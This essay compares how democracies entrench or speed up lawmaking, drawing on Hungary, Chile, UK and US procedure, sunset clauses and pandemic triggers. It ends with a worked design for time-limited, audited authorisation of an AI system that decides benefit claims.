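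The doctrine also gives judges a say over their own power. In 2015 the court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians and other outsiders a role in appointing senior judges. Parliament had passed it almost unanimously. The judges said they were protecting the courts' independence, while critics thought they were protecting their control over appointments. Parliament can't easily settle that dispute with another amendment, because the same court would review it.

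### Hungary's constitution of 2011

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democrat ally won 52.7 percent of the vote in Hungary and 68.1 percent of the seats. That was enough to amend the constitution, which took a single two-thirds vote in parliament's only chamber. *The Trajectory of Democracy*, Scheppele's 2013 testimony to a US government commission, describes one remaining obstacle. Since 1995, parliament had needed a four-fifths vote before it could start drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds vote could remove that rule, and Fidesz removed it a month into its term.

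Kovács and Tóth, in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, count ten changes to the old constitution within half a year, including one that reduced the Constitutional Court's powers. Members of the governing coalition introduced a new constitution on March 14, 2011, and parliament adopted it 35 days later, on April 18. The vote was 262 to 44, and two opposition parties boycotted it, according to D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011).

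The government had serious arguments for a new constitution. Hungary was the only former communist country in Central and Eastern Europe that hadn't adopted an entirely new one, and the preamble of its heavily amended 1949 constitution described the text as temporary. Osvat and Osvat (2011) write that Orbán had made the plan clear during the campaign. His opponents warned about it between the two rounds of voting, and voters still gave Fidesz two-thirds of the seats. Hungarian Review's *May There Be Peace, Freedom and Accord* defends the laws that followed as democratic and argues that critics' doubts were mainly political, because Hungary had never had such a stable and united supermajority.

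Scheppele disagrees, saying that Fidesz never proposed changing the whole constitutional system during the campaign. Even if voters did know about the plan, the mandate was weaker than the number of seats suggests. Nearly half of voters had chosen other parties, and the government never put the new constitution to a referendum.

Critics also objected to how the constitution bound later governments. It referred more than 50 times to cardinal laws, which need a two-thirds vote to pass or change, and used them for matters such as taxes, pensions and family policy. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) that elections would matter less if a new majority couldn't change such policies. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, by Bánkuti and two colleagues, argued that Fidesz had given itself great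 freedom to act while entrenching its policies and appointees.

Two years later, the government made constitutional amendments harder to challenge in court. The Fourth Amendment took 31 days from proposal to adoption in early 2013. *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) describes how it continued a practice of adding provisions to the constitution after the Constitutional Court had rejected them. The amendment also barred the court from judging the substance of amendments. India's judges had struck down a similar ban in 1980, but by the time of the Hungarian amendment, Fidesz had chosen nine of the Constitutional Court's 15 members.

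### The same tool in new hands

The advantage that had helped Fidesz passed to its opponents in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of Fidesz's victory in 2022. The new government published its 17th Amendment to the constitution on June 22 and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament adopted it on July 13. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, and restored a retirement age of 70, which removed four constitutional judges. Sulyok signed it (Euronews, *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate*, 2026).

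The amendment also removed some of the old majority's constraints on later governments. *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments"; Molnár, 2026) describes the plan to reduce the number of cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority to change. Governments without that majority can now change more policies. The Constitutional Court also regained its full power to review laws on taxes and budgets, which restrains Tisza as well as its successors.

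Waiting could have been dangerous for the new government. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, explains that Fidesz appointees on a budget council could have blocked the budget, and the president, Sulyok, could then have dissolved parliament. About 70 percent of Hungarians supported his removal. But the amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years in office, and it is hard to see why that was urgent. The limit counts past service, so 22 of the 52 Fidesz members can't stand again.

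Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares the judges' retirement age with Fidesz's attempt to force out senior judges in 2011, which the EU's top court found unlawful. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, accept that restoring the rule of law may justify removing some officials, but consider five days far too short for consultation. They would have removed every constitutional judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement, which would have affected more judges but been based on how they got the job instead of their age. They also wanted the opposition to have a real role in choosing replacements, with safeguards against stalling.

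Verfassungsblog points out that the two-thirds rule no longer forces parties to compromise, because such majorities have become normal in Hungary. Tisza has promised a new constitution after broad consultation. Tüske (2026) reports in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* that the party also plans a more proportional electoral law within 18 months to two years after that, to make two-thirds majorities rarer. In a fully proportional system, 54 percent of the vote would leave a party well short of two-thirds of the seats. But Tisza would have to give up an advantage it now has, so the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues suggests it will pass the law mainly if it fears that Fidesz might benefit from the current system next.

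### Chile's rejected drafts

Chile gave voters the final decision on its proposed constitution. After mass protests in 2019, 78 percent of voters in a 2020 referendum supported writing a new constitution. The elected convention needed two-thirds of its 155 members to approve each article. The main right-wing list had only 37 seats, so the convention could approve articles without its support. The convention finished a 388-article draft within its one-year limit, but about 62 percent of voters rejected it in September 2022.

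In the next attempt, a committee of experts wrote a first text, and a newly elected council revised it by three-fifths majorities. This time right-wing parties had enough seats to act alone, and in December 2023 about 56 percent of voters rejected their draft too. Within two years, opposite sides had each held a large majority, and the requirement for a supermajority hadn't made either of them compromise. Both texts were stopped only when voters rejected them in referendums.

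Referendums are a blunt check, because Chileans had to accept or reject hundreds of articles together. The results also left Chile with the 1980 constitution from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, although later governments had amended it heavily. Some of the change in opinion between 2020 and 2022 may reflect who voted, since turnout rose from about 51 percent to 86 percent after voting became compulsory.

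Chile made gradual reform easier in August 2022, when its Congress lowered the threshold for constitutional amendments to four-sevenths of members, from three-fifths or two-thirds depending on the chapter. Congress can now correct a bad article without replacing the whole text, but a temporary majority also needs fewer allies to remove a check on its power.

### Locked-in errors and removable checks

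Rules that make a constitution harder to change protect its mistakes as well as its safeguards. In Hungary, such rules would have restrained Fidesz in 2011, but they would also have made it harder for Tisza to undo Fidesz's changes.

| Device | Fidesz in 2011 | Tisza in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of seats | Could act alone | Could act alone |
| Four-fifths of seats, with the rule protecting itself | Would have needed opposition votes | Would have needed opposition votes, including to remove Fidesz's appointees |
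| Second vote after an election | Would have waited until 2014 | Would normally have waited until 2030 |
| Court review of amendments | Would have depended on judges whom Fidesz was replacing | Would have depended on judges elected under Fidesz |
| Referendum | Uncertain | Would probably have approved the president's removal |

Having to wait for an election might not have stopped Fidesz. It won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, with about 45 percent of the party-list vote, under an electoral law it had rewritten. The wait is a better test of public support if the electoral law cannot be changed during it.

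Drafting speed hardly limited either party, since Fidesz took 35 days to pass a whole constitution and Tisza passed its amendment 21 days after publishing it. But AI could increase the volume of change. Scheppele said that even Hungarian lawyers couldn't keep up with the constitution, its amendments, dozens of cardinal laws and thousands of pages of ordinary law. With AI, a majority could produce a similar package in days and search the legal code for every check it had enough votes to remove. If a court rejected a law, the majority could also redraft it as a constitutional amendment before the public had understood the ruling.

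Opponents can use AI too, and five days might be enough for a model to compare a long amendment with existing law and find a clause that removes a check. But people still have to decide whether the clause is dangerous, agree on a response and persuade others. Outside review takes even longer. On March 26, 2011, parliamentarians at the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on Hungary's new constitution. The commission adopted its opinion in mid-June, two months after the vote on the constitution. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that on December 11–12 the commission will consider Sulyok's removal, almost five months after it took effect.

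Faster drafting weakens any protection that relies on laws taking effort to write, but it doesn't weaken a fixed waiting period. A parliament that spends 35 days on each amendment could pass 41 in a four-year term, and about twice as many if it worked twice as fast. If each amendment needs a second vote after an election, the parliament can't complete any within a single term, however quickly it writes them.

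The drawbacks of such rules also grow as society changes faster, because errors stay in force while new problems appear. In 2011, the Venice Commission recommended reserving two-thirds requirements for areas with a strong reason for them, such as core rights and judicial guarantees, and leaving subjects like tax and family policy to ordinary majorities. The benefits office could divide its rules similarly. Its managers could rewrite forms and guidance every month, while any change to the 8 percent audit limit would need approval from an outside body and would take effect only after a delay.

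## Ways to act faster under democratic control

A government that keeps its waiting periods can still act quickly if legislators agree in advance how a debate will end, who may act without a new law, or what will happen if a measurement passes a limit. Democracies have long made such arrangements, and the results depend heavily on who can change the arrangements later.

### Three earlier adaptations

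In January 1881, the British government asked the House of Commons for power to imprison suspects in Ireland without trial. The Commons had no rule for ending a debate while members still wanted to speak, so Irish members led by Charles Parnell kept talking. Prime Minister William Gladstone complained that a sixth of the session had passed and the House had completed only the first reading of one bill (Lee, 2020, *Archibald Milman and the Evolution of the Closure*). On February 2, after a sitting of about 41 hours, Speaker Henry Brand stopped the debate on his own authority and called the vote.

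The next day the House adopted a written rule. A minister could ask the House to declare a bill urgent, which required a three-to-one majority with at least 300 members voting. The Speaker could then write temporary rules for that bill. Gladstone had worried that a government might use such a power against the official opposition as well as the Irish members, and the opposition insisted on limiting it to one bill at a time. Parnell's members had no say in these safeguards, because the House had suspended more than 30 of them a few hours earlier for disrupting its proceedings.

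The three-to-one requirement didn't last. Under the rule Gladstone proposed in 1882, about 200 votes were enough to close a debate, according to Hansard, the record of debates. One opponent in Hansard warned of "an imperious Minister, working with an obedient majority and a subservient Speaker". That fear was exaggerated at first. In 1892 The Spectator, a weekly magazine, noted that the House still never voted to close a debate without the consent of whoever was in the chair. The rule didn't end obstruction either, since an all-night sitting in 1887 got through only 12 lines of a bill.

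Today a Commons majority can set the timetable for a bill before the debate begins. The Commons is no longer paralysed, but the minority has lost most of its power to delay. Eric Metcalfe of the human rights group JUSTICE told the inquiry for the House of Lords Constitution Committee's report *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years when Parliament had refused a government's request to speed up a bill.

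The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 came from a different pressure. Congress couldn't write detailed rules for banks, employers and broadcasters itself, so in the 1930s it gave much of that work to agencies. Critics objected that officials were making law without a common procedure. In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill with much stricter requirements, and the 1946 law was a compromise. Agencies could issue binding rules without a vote in Congress if they gave public notice of proposed rules, took comments and accepted review by the courts.

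After the Administrative Procedure Act passed, courts and presidents added requirements until an important rule could take years. The Act lets agencies skip notice and comment for "good cause", and they often do. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Some of those rules were urgent, or the agency had no discretion over their content. But officials have more reason to look for an exception when the normal process takes years.

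Parliaments changed much faster in 2020, when meeting in person could spread COVID-19. Brazil's Senate voted remotely on March 20, and the European Parliament voted by email six days later. The House of Commons agreed in April to let up to 120 members take part by video, and held its first remote vote in May. Members on video had to be on a list drawn up in advance to speak, and couldn't interrupt a minister who dodged a question.

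The Commons had made these arrangements temporary, and in May the government let them lapse although many members objected. In June, members who could travel stood in a queue hundreds of metres long to vote in person, while some who were shielding at home temporarily could not vote. An expiry date can therefore end a useful change as easily as a dangerous one, especially if the government controls whether a renewal reaches a vote.

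### What legislators can decide in advance

Six devices let a government act before legislators have debated the particular case.

| Device | What legislators settle first | Who can stop the action | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold trigger | The measurement, the limit and the response | Courts, or legislators by changing the law | Nearly all the time needed for a new decision |
| Sunset clause | A power and its end date | Legislators, by not renewing it | Some debate at the start, though renewal takes time later |
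| Delegated authority with a veto | The limits within which an agency may act | Legislators, if they vote in time | A new bill for each decision |
| Package vote | Who draws up the list and how the vote works | Legislators, but only by rejecting the whole list | Separate bargaining over every item |
| Regulatory trial | Who takes part, under which rules and for how long | The regulator | The wait for a permanent law, but only for participants |
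| Standing citizens' assembly | How to choose members and who must answer them | The elected parliament | The months needed to set up a new assembly |

In April 2021, Germany passed a law that triggered pandemic restrictions automatically. Curfews and limits on meetings applied in any district where the seven-day total of new reported infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The restrictions began two days later, without another vote, and ended after five working days below the threshold. The law expired on June 30, and the constitutional court later upheld its main restrictions.

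The trigger clearly saved time, but its effect on infections is hard to separate from the effects of vaccination and warmer weather. It also depended on a number that rose with more testing and fell when health offices reported late. Whoever measures that number can partly control when the trigger applies, so the agency the trigger restrains shouldn't be the only one collecting the data.

Delegated authority lets officials make many decisions under one law. Enow suggests that standing expert bodies could make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives, subject to audit and review. Legislators could keep a veto over individual decisions, but a veto works only if they can use it. Congress used to reserve the right to cancel some executive decisions without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended that in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), ruling that such a measure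 had to go to the president like any other bill. When both houses voted in 2019 to end President Trump's border emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

Many UK regulations stand unless either house of Parliament votes against them, usually within 40 days. Legislators rarely use this veto, and the Commons last did so in 1979. Requiring a vote of approval instead gives legislators more control, because a measure doesn't take effect if they're too busy to consider it.

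Package votes keep local objections from blocking a goal that most legislators share. Nearly every member of Congress wanted to save money on military bases, but not by closing the one in their own district. After Congress made large closures harder in 1977, the Pentagon closed almost none for a decade. Congress then had independent commissions draw up lists of bases to close, which the president and Congress could reject only as a whole.

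In the 2005 round of military base closures, the Pentagon published its proposals on May 13, and a commission held hearings and changed some of them. The House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the final list, which became binding 180 days after the first proposals. Carrying it out took until 2011. GAO found that the cost rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion, so a quick decision can rest on inaccurate estimates. This method, with a single vote on the whole list, suits cases where people agree on the goal but disagree about who should bear the loss. It would be dangerous for a list of changes to people's rights, because one bad item could pass with fifty good ones.

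A regulatory trial limits the damage from a mistake by restricting who takes part, but its results help only if legislators wait for them. In 2007, France began a planned three-year trial of a wage supplement for low earners in selected areas. Parliament extended the supplement nationwide in December 2008, about five months before the evaluators published their final report.

Citizens' assemblies save the least time, because members still have to learn about a subject and discuss it. Belgium's German-speaking Community set up a permanent system in 2019. A council of 24 citizens chooses topics for assemblies of randomly selected residents, and politicians have to give reasons if they reject a recommendation. The system is too new and too small to show much about speed. An assembly can't help with a decision due within days, but it could settle a recurring question beforehand, such as how many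 wrongly refused benefit claims people would accept in return for faster payments.

### Real and routine sunset reviews

Australia's experience shows that a temporary power can last for decades. In 2003 its parliament allowed ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, to compel people to answer questions and to hold them for up to seven days. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 3, 2025-26* (2025) records that the government didn't want an expiry date, but accepted a three-year limit to win the opposition's support. Parliament had extended the powers five times by 2020.

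*The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) calls the sunset clause a "spoonful of sugar" that made the law easier to accept. The law gave ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, powers to question and detain people. In 2006 parliament extended it for ten years, although a parliamentary committee had recommended five. In 2012 the official monitor of security laws, Bret Walker, found no scenario that required the detention power, which ASIO had never used. He also made six recommendations to restrain the questioning power, and parliament adopted one. In 2014 parliament extended both powers before the next scheduled review had taken place.

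Later events were slightly more favourable to sunset clauses. Parliament abolished the detention power in 2020, and in June 2026 the government dropped a plan to make the questioning power permanent. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* reports that the power will instead expire three years after the new law begins. Each expiry date gave critics a chance to bargain, but the government also used it to seek broader powers. The bills that renewed the questioning power in 2020 and 2026 both widened the grounds for using it.

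A renewal vote can also give legislators little control if it covers many powers at once. British MPs voted every six months on the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020. New Law Journal's *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (2022) reports that a cross-party committee criticised these votes as "take it or leave it", because MPs couldn't reject one power and keep the rest.

Many US states have tried sunset laws for whole agencies since the 1970s. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the early reviews probably removed some agencies of little value, but the remaining agencies then learned how to survive the reviews, which became routine. By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits.

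Economic studies are more favourable. Sobel and Dove (2016) compared the 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. That doesn't show that the reviews were careful, since a useful rule also disappears if nobody renews it. The Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws, summarises a study by its researcher Ryan Quandt in *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* The study associates agency sunsets with a 27 to 60 percent rise in economic output per person over time. Such a large effect from reviewing state agencies is hard to believe, and other differences between the states probably explain much of it. Quandt also concludes that the gains come once and depend on a real chance of expiry and a legislature with enough capacity to do the reviews, which is more modest and fits the history better.

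Review capacity could soon be the main constraint. If a legislature has *N* temporary powers in force and each lasts *L* years, it has to review *N*/*L* of them a year. Sixty powers that last three years require 20 reviews a year, but 60 that last six months require 120. A committee that can do 30 proper reviews a year would have to approve most of the 120 without one. If AI makes temporary powers quicker to draft, legislators will need to reserve the shortest time limits for the most dangerous powers.

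### Whether hurried laws need more correction

The Lords inquiry of 2009 found little proof that rushed laws are bad laws, though many lawyers believe they are. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the inquiry that hurried legislation is "invariably bad". When peers asked for examples, the society's witness couldn't name any that had proved redundant or unworkable, apart from the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Even that Act may have been only partly rushed, since the Commons passed the bill in a day but the Lords seem to have kept to their usual intervals between stages.

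Parliament also fast-tracks bills to correct laws that it passed at normal speed. The House of Lords Constitution Committee listed about 50 fast-tracked bills, nearly all since 1974. Seven of them dealt with errors, oversights or doubts in existing laws, and none of those laws is on the list. A 1990 bill, for instance, spared owners of holiday caravans a local tax that an earlier law had accidentally imposed on them.

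Lewallen (2016), in *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"*, studied corrected bills in the US Senate from 1981 to 2012. Drafting errors were related to new majorities, inexperienced committee members and committee workload, and funding for the Senate's drafting office could also make a difference. Results from Hungary also cast doubt on a simple link between speed and error. Among 738 laws that its parliament passed and then amended within the same term between 1990 and 2014, longer laws needed significantly more amendments, but laws passed quickly did not. These figures leave out laws that parliament didn't amend, so haste could still make a first mistake more likely.

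If workload and length matter more than the number of days, AI could help by checking a bill's cross-references overnight, but it could also hurt by giving a committee three times as many pages to read.

Haste also causes more obvious problems. The Clerk of the Commons told the Lords inquiry that outsiders have practically no chance to comment on the fastest bills. John Chilcot, a former senior civil servant, said the temptation to add a few convenient but non-urgent clauses to an emergency bill was "nearly irresistible". Officials could use AI to keep many such clauses drafted in advance.

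The committee called for sunset clauses and for fast-tracked laws to be reviewed within one year if possible and two at most. It also wanted ministers to justify fast-tracking a law. The government agreed to provide these justifications, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010), but the Institute for Government says no comprehensive reform has followed.

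On April 12, 2025, Parliament gave ministers emergency powers over steelworks in one day. In the debate, a member of the Constitution Committee complained that the government hadn't answered some of the committee's standard questions, including whether the bill had a sunset clause and, if not, why. Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025) records a proposal from the opposition peer Lord Hunt to end the powers after a year. The bill became law without that limit. Fourteen months later, the Commons was still considering a clause to repeal the law, as part of a slower bill to nationalise steel companies. Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* describes a Lords amendment that allows ministers to extend the new bill's time limit only in increments. Peers had time to add this kind of safeguard to the second bill, which the emergency law lacked.

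### Default rules and blank cheques

Several proposals from 2026 would make delay trigger an action. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes that Congress give a new AI regulator firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if the regulator misses them. Congress did this in the 1980s with bans on dumping untreated hazardous waste that would apply if the Environmental Protection Agency didn't set its own standards in time.

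A default changes who gains from delay. Companies normally benefit when a regulator is slow, but if a strict rule will otherwise apply in June, they have a reason to help the regulator finish by May. But legislators have to write the default before they know what the regulator will learn. A limit on AI models that seems strict today could be irrelevant in two years or ban something harmless.

Other plans Kornbluh describes would decide how to respond to a danger before it appears. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give US science, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. A proposal in an expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and would require companies to prove beforehand that the shutdown works. These proposals cover AI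 companies, but a legislature could apply the same conditions to its own agencies' AI systems.

Critics object that authority granted in advance becomes unlimited in practice, and the pandemic provides good evidence for this. Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* quotes the MPs' committee's finding that sunset clauses "can allow for stronger and broader powers than would otherwise be passed". The government itself recognised that Parliament might not have approved the Act in the same way without such a clause. Having accepted the powers partly because they would expire, members then had to vote on them all together.

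Refusing to grant any authority in advance is also risky, because officials in a hurry may act without it, as DOGE did when it cancelled humanities grants. A narrow power is safer than a broad one or none at all. Legislators can name the decisions it covers, cap how often officials may use it, and give someone other than those officials control of the measurements and the renewal. The power is probably too broad if officials could use it for a purpose nobody mentioned in the debate.

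### A six-month authorisation for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system to decide 2,000 claims a week. Parliament first passes a general law on such systems, and passing it may take a year. After that, each new system needs only a vote in parliament, perhaps within 30 days. The vote allows this system to decide claims for one named benefit for 26 weeks. The agency can't use the system to impose fraud penalties, and it can't raise the weekly cap or change the conditions.

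An independent auditor checks 200 random decisions a week and normally expects about 10 errors. A rule that suspended the system after any week with 16 or more errors (at least 8 percent) would react quickly. But it would also suspend the system needlessly about once in 22 weeks, so the chance of this happening at least once in six months would be about 70 percent. Managers would soon ask parliament to relax the limit.

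Requiring two such weeks in a row cuts that chance to about 5 percent. If the true error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the stricter test would take about two and a half weeks on average to stop the system, instead of just over one. The extra wait would mean roughly 140 more wrong decisions. Parliament should choose the test openly before the system starts, because during a bad month, managers will prefer whichever test keeps the system running.

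During a suspension, staff decide new claims until the auditor approves the repair. If the agency replaces the AI model, it has to test the new version on cases the auditor has already checked, and the 26 weeks don't restart.

The renewal vote needs its own timetable. The auditor checks 3,600 decisions in the first 18 weeks, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. It then has four weeks to write and publish a report, and parliament has four weeks to debate it. Parliament can't vote on renewal before the report appears, which prevents the kind of early extension that Australia's parliament passed in 2014. Members can renew the system for simple claims and drop it for complicated ones, and the system stops if they don't vote.

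That last rule works only if the agency can manage without the system. If each caseworker can decide 25 claims a week, 80 caseworkers could decide all 2,000. If the agency had laid off 60 of them, the other 20 could decide only 500, and the backlog would grow by 1,500 a week. Members would then have to choose between renewing a bad system and leaving thousands of people without money, and most would probably renew it.

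The agency could avoid this by giving the system a random half of the claims for the first six months and keeping 40 caseworkers to handle the rest. It would give up half the possible savings in wages, but it would still have people who knew how to do the work if the system stopped. If the auditor also checked 200 of the caseworkers' decisions a week, parliament could see whether the system made more mistakes than they did.
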